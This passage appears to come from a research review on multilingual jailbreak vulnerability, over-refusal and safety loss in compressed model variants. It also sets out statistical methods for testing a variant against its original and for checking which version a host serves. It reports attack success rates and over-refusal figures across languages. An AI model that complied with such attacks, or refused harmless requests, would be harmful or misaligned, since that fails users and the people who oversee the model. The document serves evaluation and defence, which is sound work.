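| South Korea, Korean | 52.8% | 74.2% | 4.9% | 97.8% |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 57.0% | 80.0% | 9.1% | 68.7% |

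Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded almost three times as often in the UAE as in the US, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted more than 90% of attacks everywhere. Llama 4 Maverick did best in the UAE, and GPT-5.4 resisted German attacks slightly better than American ones. A developer can't assume that its model is safest in English, or that the gap between languages or countries will be the same size as a competitor's.

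One possible explanation is that models understand some languages less well. To test this, Choi and colleagues gave the ten models 500 general-knowledge questions in each language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). But a weak model may do badly on both measures in every language, which would produce a correlation by itself. The researchers therefore removed the averages, which amounts to calculating

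adjusted score = score − model's average − language's average + overall average

for the knowledge test, and the same for attack success. The correlation fell to −0.03. So a model that is unusually poor at Turkish, compared with its own results elsewhere and with other models' Turkish, is no easier to attack in Turkish.

This adjustment also removes any weakness that all ten models share in a language, so it can't completely rule out ability as the explanation. But the language averages don't fit that explanation well either. The models' average knowledge score was higher in Spanish (87.7%) than in Turkish (84.5%), yet Spanish attacks succeeded more often. Language also helped predict attack success after the researchers accounted for the model and its knowledge score.

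The design can't separate the effect of language from the effect of country. The Spanish result might come from the Spanish language, from the subjects that matter in Spain, or from better-written attacks. Local subjects alone explain little, since attacks about them succeeded only 1.1 points more often than attacks about shared subjects, though the shared ones also contained local details. Choi and colleagues suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

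Their second test suggests that the country matters more than the language. The researchers hid a breach of local custom in an ordinary request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you present. The models noticed 69.5% of these problems in the American scenarios and 37.7% in the Indian ones. For seven countries, the researchers also tried the prompts in English, and the average barely changed, so translating a user's question would probably not fix the gap.

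The same study included 27 models built for particular countries, and some seemed safe because they hadn't understood the attack. Attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. India's Sarvam-105B properly refused 63.7% of attacks and gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to 1.6%. Comparisons of national and global models should therefore count these answers separately from refusals.

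### Separating language from setting

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied language and country independently. They wrote 670 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, each in four versions that paired English or Korean with a setting in the United States or South Korea. Korean speakers replaced American references with comparable local ones, such as South Korea's Anheung test site for the US military site at Groom Lake. Another 565 requests had no local references, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored up to 100 depending on how many harmful details from a checklist they contained, with more weight on the most dangerous ones.

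Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and moving the setting from the US to South Korea lowered it by about 4 points. South Korea nevertheless had the second-worst average in *XL-SafetyBench*.

The four versions also show whether language and setting interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Let H be the average harm score for a version. Then

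interaction = [H(English, US) − H(Korean, US)] − [H(English, Korea) − H(Korean, Korea)].

The first bracket is the drop from switching to Korean in American scenarios, and the second is the same drop in Korean scenarios. If the two drops are equal, the interaction is zero and the effects of language and scenario country add up. The interaction was 7.7 points for K-EXAONE and 7.0 points for Kanana 2, both Korean models. Korean made these models safer mainly when the request was about America, so a test that only translated American scenarios would overstate how safe they are for people in South Korea. None of the other 12 models showed an interaction that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

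Korean looked safer here but less safe in *XL-SafetyBench*, probably in large part because the attacks in *XL-SafetyBench* were written in Korean from the start. Lee and colleagues had refined their disguises in English against American models, and translation may have made them less effective. When they made the same requests without the disguises, five closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open-weight models complied more, by 6.0 points. A translated jailbreak can therefore make a model look safe in a language where a plain request would succeed.

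Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 configurations of closed models, 22 of which were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores both in English alone and across four languages including English. Twelve other models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English makes up a quarter of the four-language set, the model's average in the other three languages was about 0.49. The perfect scores are encouraging, but a small gap between languages can't show up when a model passes every test.

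### Harmless requests, dialects and smaller languages

Outside English, refusals of harmless requests mostly rise, while refusals of harmful ones rise in some cases and fall in others. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that one small open model refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in 11 other languages, while its refusals of unsafe prompts hardly changed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found more refusals of harmless prompts in the Indian language than in English in all 20 comparisons. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English. Some of the apparent improvement in safety in other languages is therefore over-refusal.

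Behaviour can also change within one language. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and into five regional dialects. One model, Karnak, gave unsafe or borderline answers 21.5% of the time in standard Arabic and 25.4% on average in the dialects, while another, ALLaM, showed no reliable change (7.4% and 6.6%). People mostly use dialect in everyday conversation, so a test in standard Arabic could understate how often Karnak's users would get such answers.

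Models plausibly refuse harmful prompts less reliably in West African languages than in English, but the evidence for the very large reported gap is weak. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The test used only 14 prompts per language. The English prompts were blunt, while many of the others were framed as folklore, history or fiction, which may account for some of the difference. The software also counted refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have recorded a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance.

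### Local facts

Language can also affect the accuracy of answers, even when the model does not refuse. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on the day's news for two weeks in February 2026. The researchers took 2,100 multiple-choice questions from six regional BBC services and asked each in the language of the article, with web search on.

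The chatbots' average accuracy was 91.3% for the US and Canada and 79.3% for Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so the problem was specific to Hindi. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder to find, but Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared stories on the same subject.

The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages about the same subject with different details. One BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while models answered from English sources that put it at 10% to 12%. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. Across all languages, 71.5% of errors occurred because the models failed to find a suitable source or used one with different details.

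These errors may leave a Hindi speaker with a false belief and a citation that makes it look reliable, although they are not attempts to deceive and differ from the omissions that local content law can require. Since the fault lies mostly in the search system, a developer could serve identical weights in India and Canada, pass every comparison of the models themselves, and still give Indian users less accurate news. Real users would probably see more errors than these figures suggest, because accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

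### Separating a variant from its language

The four-way design of *ROK-FORTRESS* also works for comparing variants of a model. Suppose a developer compresses a model for a new market and sends the same harmful requests to the original and compressed versions, in English and in the local language. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

| | English | Local language | Effect of language |
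|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Variant | 86% | 66% | −20 points |
| Effect of variant | −4 points | −14 points | |

The variant refuses 66% of the time in the local language, while the original refuses 90% of the time in English. Of this 24-point difference, 10 points come from the original's own lower refusal rate in the local language, and the variant accounts for the other 14. A regulator who compares only these two rates may blame compression for all 24 points. A developer that tests both versions only in English sees a 4-point shift and misses most of the 14-point drop in the local language.

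The interaction is −14 − (−4) = −10 points. Without it, the variant would have refused 76% of local requests. An interaction combines the random errors of four rates instead of two, so it takes more prompts to measure than a single shift.

The 14-point shift shows what local users lose when the variant replaces the original. A shift of zero would not prove that they are well protected, since both versions could be equally poor in their language. The developer also needs to report the original's local score.

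Comparing the two versions within one language can also reduce the effect of a judge model's mistakes. The judge may label answers less accurately in the local language, but it will often make similar mistakes on both versions, and these partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when a tester compares English with the local language. People therefore checked the judge's labels in a joint exercise covering ten languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

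### Whether compression widens the gap

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) points out that communities whose languages have little training data often have little computing power too. The people most likely to get a compressed model may therefore be those whose languages the model handled worst even before compression.

The most direct test of safety suggests that compression makes this worse. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested the safety of quantized models with 7 to 8 billion weights in English, Korean and Arabic. Safety deteriorated more in Korean and Arabic than in English, as in the invented example. Keeping the most critical weights at 16 bits reduced the damage.

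Their results on bias were less consistent. After 4-bit GPTQ compression, the share of sentence pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stereotyped sentence rose from 65.1% to 66.1% in English and fell from 56.9% to 56.7% in French, though changes this small may be noise. An unbiased model would choose the stereotyped sentence half the time.

Studies of general ability disagree about whether quantization harms other languages more than English. In *UniComp* (2026), GPTQ left Llama-3.1-8B with a knowledge score of 99.9 but a multilingual score of 90.1. The gap was smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B. Languages with little training data did not consistently lose more than widely used ones. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra loss in other languages for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

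One cause might be the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ rely on. If the samples are in English, these methods could preserve performance in English at the expense of other languages. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes English-only samples as standard practice and proposes a small correction for each language, which adds about 0.12% to the number of parameters. But sample text in other languages brought no significant improvement in the Llama 3.3 70B tests, which used a different compression method.

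Compression therefore probably widens the safety gap between languages in some small models. The tests on Llama 3.3 70B measured ability, not refusals, so they can't show whether compression would affect a large hosted model's refusals equally in every language. A host that compresses such a model would have to run all four cells of the comparison to find out.

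## How to test a variant against its original

Quality scores and bit widths do not reliably show whether a variant has kept its original's refusals, honesty or even treatment of groups, so a developer has to compare the two versions directly. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. List every variant that users will get, the alignment properties to test and the languages those users write in.
2. For each property, choose an equivalence margin, the largest shift that will count as no meaningful difference, before seeing any results.
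3. Send the same prompts to the original, to the variant and to a null version, meaning a copy whose changes should be harmless.
4. Label the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Calculate the shift and its uncertainty, and compare them with the margin.
6. Release the variant, repair it, or test more prompts if the result is unclear.

The list should name exact files. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compressed models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ and varied only which passages of sample text the two methods used. In five of eight comparisons, changing the passages changed which method scored better. A rebuilt file is therefore a new variant, even if it keeps the same label. The list should also include languages, because Al Hakim and colleagues found that compression can harm safety more in some languages than in others.

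### Pairing the replies

A tester could send each version its own random sample of prompts, but one sample might happen to be harder. Sending both versions the same prompts removes this source of error and shows which answers changed. Kaya tested Llama-3.2-3B this way on 400 jailbreak prompts:

| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
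| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The two versions got the same label on 333 prompts. Only the other 67, the discordant pairs, provide evidence about a shift. Compliance fell by (54 − 13) ÷ 400, or about 10 points, and churn was 67 ÷ 400, or about 17%.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. If compression had made no overall difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. A split as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur less than once in a million sets of 67 tosses.

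Pairing also saves prompts. The standard error of a paired shift is

SE = √[(churn − shift²) ÷ n],

which gives 2.0 points here. Two separate samples of 400 with the same rates would have a standard error of 3.4 points and would need about three times as many prompts to match it. The saving varies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median saving of 2.15 times across 40 pairs of models, while Singh estimates 4.2 times from 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals.

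### Churn and the null version

Churn by itself is poor evidence of harm, because labels change even when nothing important has. Kaya used 8-bit copies of three models as null versions. The copies predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original's exactly, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The rate of harmful replies changed little, with shifts from −1.2 to +0.7 points, none significantly different from zero. These were forced-start replies, and many were close to the border between complying and refusing.

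Some test results change even when the model's weights stay the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gave Llama-3.1-8B about 25,000 test questions, then repeated the test and also ran it on other software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or back, while accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points. They also tested two compressed versions, which changed a similar share of answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first lost no accuracy, but the second lost 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain.

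Testing a null version shows how much churn, the share of prompts whose labels change, would have happened anyway. Without that comparison, a tester who saw labels change on 10% of prompts might conclude that compression had damaged the model. In Kaya's test, churn at 4 bits was between 8% and 19%, roughly twice the 8-bit figure. The decision should still depend on the net shift in labels, because even when churn is high, changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

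A variant can behave differently from its original even when its score is unchanged. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as its original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right.

The safest null version is the original itself, run a second time on the same service with the same settings. If the service samples its replies randomly, the second run also shows how much churn the sampling causes. In Kaya's tests, two sampled runs of the same unmodified model got different labels on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B. An 8-bit copy isn't always a safe null version, since political censorship came back in the 8-bit copy of R1 1776.

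Repeating each prompt reduces this noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared small numbers of replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of 20 replies. The label from one reply matched the majority for 92.5% of prompts, and the label from three replies matched it for 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that three or fewer replies per prompt can miss failures that appear in later replies. Extra prompts usually help more than extra replies when estimating an average shift, but repeating prompts is essential when one particular failure would matter.

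### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a developer tests a variant on 50 harmful requests. The variant complies with four that the original refused and refuses one that the original fulfilled. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test, because five coin tosses often split 4 to 1 or more unevenly. But compliance rose by 6 percentage points in the sample, and the true rise could plausibly be 13. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a developer could get almost any variant approved by testing very few prompts.

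Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the two versions differ by at least the margin unless the data rule this out. The tester calculates a 90% interval, which is the measured shift plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The versions count as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. If only a worsening matters, the tester checks only the end of the interval on that side. Either way, a variant that is worse by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

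A hypothetical test of 1,600 harmful requests shows the possible decisions. The margin is a rise of 2 percentage points in compliance, and 160 labels change in each case.

| Newly complied | Newly refused | Shift (points) | 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 76 | +0.5 | −0.8 to +1.8 | Pass |
| 96 | 64 | +2.0 | +0.7 to +3.3 | Unclear, so test more prompts |
| 120 | 40 | +5.0 | +3.7 to +6.3 | Fail |

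In the middle row, the variant is almost certainly worse than the original, but the test can't show whether it is worse by more than the margin.

Kaya's results include a case of too little data. By the judge's labels, the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals within 5 points in the forced-start test. The human labels also showed no significant shift, but they covered far fewer replies, and their interval for Llama, from −9.1 to +10.7 points, was too wide to establish equivalence.

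A large test can have the opposite problem. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solved puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, so all four passed the equivalence test.

Companies and researchers rarely apply this standard to compressed models. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None used a margin set in advance, and ten included no number. Singh concludes only that the evidence can't settle whether the claims are true. In Singh's collection of public test results, about 70% of comparisons for older community-made models and 78% for newer professional ones showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. These tests measured accuracy. Refusal tests usually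 have fewer prompts, so their results are probably no clearer.

### How many prompts

To rule out a worsening as large as the margin, a tester needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn ÷ margin²

prompts. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a variant that is worse by the full margin to 5%. The 0.842 gives a variant with no true shift an 80% chance of passing. With 10% churn and a margin of 5 points, n is 6.18 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05², or about 248.

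| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 75 | 464 | 1,855 |
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 | 6,183 |
| 18% | 446 | 2,783 | 11,129 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. That number also depends on churn, which the developer won't know in advance and so needs to estimate cautiously from a small pilot test. At 10% churn, the 250 safe prompts in XSTest are barely enough for a 5-point margin, and HarmBench's 400 harmful requests are enough for a margin of about 4 points. A developer who wants to promise a smaller margin needs a larger test set.

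These figures are minimums because they assume no true shift. If a variant really is 1 point worse and the margin is 2, only 1 point of the margin remains, and the test needs roughly 6,200 prompts instead of 1,546. The formula also covers only one direction, but Singh uses it for equivalence in both, where the chance of passing is about 60% rather than the stated 80%. Restoring the 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the three figures for 10% churn to about 343, 2,141 and 8,564.

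Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions on which the original gets the same result every time. This removed almost half of one large benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the changes that compression caused. The method is riskier for refusals, because the requests that the original always refuses are often the most clearly harmful, and a developer needs to know that the variant refuses them too. Dropping stable prompts also makes the shift look larger, so the tester would have to adjust the margin.

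### Rare failures

If neither version fails on any prompt, churn and the standard error are both zero, so the standard error understates the uncertainty. An upper limit on the failure rate can instead be estimated from the number of trials. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So 300 replies without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 suggest one below 0.1%.

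Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of reasoning to safety benchmarks and finds them large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 replies without that failure.

Skilled attacks can provide evidence more efficiently than extra prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean replies on a benchmark meant to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. The campaign's success rates are illustrative, and nobody knows them for a real campaign. But when the possible harm is severe, a developer still has good reason to have skilled attackers spend equal time on the original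 and the variant. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence.

### Many comparisons at once

A developer with five variants, eight languages and four properties has 160 comparisons to make. If nothing has changed, tests at the 5% level will produce about eight false alarms. Holm's correction, which Kaya used, keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it also makes small real shifts easier to miss. The tester ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no true shift. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 160, or about 0.0003, the next below 0.05 ÷ 159, and so on until one fails to meet its limit.

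A variant with no true shift can fail an equivalence test by chance. If a company will release its variants only when all 160 tests pass, and each has an 80% chance of passing, it will almost certainly have to hold the release. For an 80% chance that all of them pass, each test needs a 99.86% chance, assuming the tests are independent. At 10% churn and a 5-point margin, that takes about 860 prompts per comparison instead of 248.

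Combining results across tasks needs fewer prompts but can hide a failure in one task or language. Kübler and colleagues propose three methods. The first adds up the discordant pairs from every task, which works best when all tasks get slightly worse. The second uses only the most convincing drop, and the third combines the p-values with Fisher's method. For a model sold in eight languages, a developer should at least check the most convincing drop, because seven unaffected languages could mask a collapse in Swahili in the total. Passing a combined test would not justify a promise about each language.

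### Errors by the judge

Most of these labels come from a judge model, and its reliability depends on what it labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). Kaya's judge matched human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. Kadadekar's two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time overall but only 73.8% of the time on TruthfulQA, so judges may be less dependable for honesty than for refusals.

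Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, since they can make the same mistakes. The two judges in *SciIntBench* (2026) agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 replies. But agreement with human labels was lowest for requests with a hidden purpose, and people also agreed with each other least on those.

Judges can do much worse on replies to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Attacks and unfamiliar models produce replies in styles different from those developers used to validate the judges. The study probably understates how well judges would do in an ordinary test, because it included only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals.

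*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found a related problem across 12 models. The easier a model was to attack, the less the judge's labels for its replies matched human labels, and the judge's confidence did little to reveal this. The most vulnerable models were also small and often wrote unclear replies, which may explain the pattern. If the same is true of variants, a judge will label a badly damaged variant less accurately than its original, and the errors won't cancel out when the two are compared.

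Even errors that affect both versions equally can hide a worsening. Let sensitivity be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and specificity the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves alone. Then

measured shift = true shift × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the measured shift is only three quarters of the true shift. A variant that was 6 points worse would seem 4.5 points worse and could pass a 5-point test, so a poor judge makes equivalence easier to show. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring sensitivity and specificity on a human-labelled sample and using them to correct the rate, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that people also make errors, so their labels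 need checking before anyone uses them to correct a judge.

Kaya labelled 151 of the 562 pairs of replies from Qwen2.5-3B by hand. These were all 101 pairs in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, plus random samples of 25 pairs in which it had called both harmful and 25 in which it had called both harmless. Kaya labelled blind, with the replies in each pair in random order and the judge's labels hidden. Labelling only a sample of the pairs on which the judge gave matching labels saves work but can give wide intervals. The 25 "harmless" pairs represented 393 prompts, so a single pair that Kaya labelled differently could move the estimated shift by almost 3 percentage points. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends that people check at least 10% of replies, chosen across models and levels of judge confidence.

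### Harmless requests and the whole service

The developer has to repeat the comparison on harmless requests, with a margin for the largest acceptable rise in over-refusal. The result can depend on which harmless requests it uses. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks than the original did, but about as many of XSTest's plainly worded safe requests, so a developer that used only XSTest would have missed the increase.

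The test also needs to cover the service as users get it, with its system prompt, classifiers and software. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B with vLLM, its accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The same copy lost much less accuracy in another program, so they suspected a bug in vLLM. A test of the model file on the developer's own machines might have missed this problem.

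Testing only the full service can hide a weakness in the weights. Suppose compression doubles the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, from 10% to 20%, and a classifier blocks 90% of those replies. The share that reaches users then rises from 1% to 2%, which might fall within a 2-point margin. But if an attacker gets past the classifier or a host leaves it out, the rise is the full 10 points. Running the comparison both with and without the safeguards separates changes in the model from the effect of the safeguards.

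### Screens that save work

Fully testing every build in every language is expensive, so a cheap screen for the riskiest builds would be useful. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index is based on how a model words its refusals. Safety-trained models tend to use a few stock openings, such as "I can't help with that". In Kadadekar's tests, builds that refused less often than their originals also tended to use more varied openings and longer refusal-like text.

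The index compares a build with its original on four features: how often it uses its most common opening, how many different openings it uses, how evenly it spreads its replies among them, and how long its refusals are. It scales each change from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest change in the study, and gives more weight to features that tracked lost refusals more closely. A total below 0.10 counts as low risk.

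Kadadekar applied the index to 45 compressed builds. The index flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous builds for full testing and rated 23 as low risk, which would have roughly halved the work. The change in refusal rate alone flagged eight of the ten. With only ten such builds, the index's true detection rate could be as low as about 72%.

A developer would have to recalibrate the index before using it on other models, because Kadadekar chose the weights, scale and cutoff using the same builds that the index then rated. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, but this check kept the same four features and cutoff. Another family of models may also word its refusals differently. A regional variant that cites local law when it refuses, for example, could get a high score while refusing as often as the original. To recalibrate the index,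 the developer would need some of its own builds with known changes in refusals, and it would still have to test a few "low-risk" builds in full.

Other screens examine the model's internal activity. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that uses matched harmful and harmless prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It measures how clearly the model's internal activity separates the two kinds of prompt, and can compare the pattern with a stored record of the original. A scan takes less than a minute and needs no judge.

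The scanner works best at detecting removed safety training. Across 14 models, those with clearer separation tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but the correlation was moderate (−0.55). In a held-out test, the scanner classified ten of the 14 correctly. It missed an "uncensored" version of Llama that complied with 97% of harmful requests, because fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour without disturbing the internal pattern the scanner measures. Quantization changed the separation by at most 4.4% in the one model tested. This helps the scanner recognise a compressed copy of a known model, but it also means the scanner could miss refusals lost to rounding.

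In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model recognises danger just before it writes its first word. They identify the words that the model's internal activity makes most available and count those related to safety, such as words for risk or illegality. Their score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt gives a higher count than a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

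At 8 bits the recognition score hardly changed in any of six models. At 4 bits it fell from about 0.90 to 0.85 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of harmful replies also fell, from 20.4% to 18.8%. Another version of Qwen3 scored 0.98, yet the judge rated 34.5% of its replies harmful, though it may have misclassified the safe alternatives the model tends to offer. Recognising danger and refusing are therefore partly separate. The score can help testers judge why behaviour changed, and whether a repair should target recognition or what the model does next. Prosvirnin and colleagues warn that passing their test does not certify a model as safe.

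All these screens look for problems that somebody has already thought of. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a more open-ended method, training a tool to describe two models' internal activity with some features they share and some that belong to only one model. Researchers then examine the features that differ. These might reveal an unexpected local rule or a trait picked up during distillation, and the developer could then test for either with ordinary prompts. Like the other internal methods, this one requires access to the weights.

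### Who should set the margin

Statistics can show whether a variant is within a margin, but not how much extra harm is acceptable. Researchers have chosen different margins, such as 5 points in Kaya's study and 2 in Singh's. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reported results for wider margins. Rater disagreement is a sensible basis for a margin when the question is whether readers would notice a difference in a translation, but a poor one when the question is safety. If a model receives a million harmful requests, a 3-point rise in compliance means 30,000 more harmful answers.

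A developer that sets its own margin has an incentive to make it wide, because a 5-point margin is easier to meet than a 1-point margin and needs only a twenty-fifth as many prompts. A regulator has less reason to be lenient but may not know which tests are practical. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish their margins and reasons before testing, and for regulators to cap the margins for the most serious harms.

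There is a strong case for making those limits stricter. The expected harm depends on how many requests a shift affects and how much damage each answer could do, so a rise that is tolerable for insults may be unacceptable for help with biological weapons. A margin in percentage points can also be misleading when the original rarely fails. If the original complies with 0.5% of weapons requests, a 2-point margin would let a variant comply five times as often. A cap on the variant's own failure rate would prevent this.

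Even at 1% churn, a margin of 0.1 points would require about 62,000 prompts, and few developers could write that many realistic requests about biological weapons. For such harms, a developer could instead agree in advance to stop the release if any new failure recurs on repeated tries. The rule would need a minimum number of prompts and attack attempts, since otherwise a developer could avoid finding failures by testing very little. It might also delay a good variant because of one odd reply, but that is probably acceptable where a single answer could contribute to many deaths.

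Whatever the margin, a company has to compare every update with the original. If it compares each update only with the one before, five updates could each pass a test with a 2-point margin and together leave users with a model almost 10 points worse than the original.

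## How outsiders can check which version is served

A tester who has both versions of a model can compare them prompt by prompt, but a regulator, customer or researcher outside the company usually has only an endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests and returns text. The text doesn't show which weights, precision, system prompt or filter were used.

Outsiders can't reliably tell which version is served by asking the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues asked several open-weight models to identify themselves. The models usually named their family and developer correctly, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also change the answer with a system prompt. When the researchers added one that began "You are LLaMA", models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identified themselves correctly much less often.

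### Differences between chips and hosts

In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers, and their effects depended on which platform people used. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so someone testing Claude through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the error.

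Another fault occurred only on Google's chips and put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. The third fault, the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic described lower-quality answers, not failures to refuse, but its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the problem.

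Checking the API, the interface that other software uses, can also miss changes in an app. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes complaints about Anthropic's coding tool to three product changes in March and April 2026. Each affected different users at different times, while the API and the model's weights stayed the same.

Independent hosts add more variation for open-weight models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics competition 32 times on each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3% on the best hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been running old software that ignored the customer's choice of how much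 the model should reason. Its score rose to 93.3% within days of a fix, so the weights had not caused the gap.

Moonshot AI checks the hosts of its Kimi K2 models itself. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and examines the "tool calls", the structured commands with which a model runs a search or another program. It compares when the host's copy calls a tool with when Moonshot's own service does. If both call a tool on B requests, only the host's copy does on H, and only Moonshot's does on M, then

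agreement = 2B ÷ (2B + H + M).

Moonshot's service scored only about 76% when compared with itself, because its answers vary randomly. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 73%. These are some of its results for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025:

| Host | Agreement with Moonshot's service | Tool calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Above 73% | 100% |
| Google Vertex | Above 73% | 85.8% |
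| Together | Above 73% | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% |

An earlier model, Kimi K2 0905, varied more. Nebius's copy called tools about half as often as Moonshot's (644 times, compared with 1,274).

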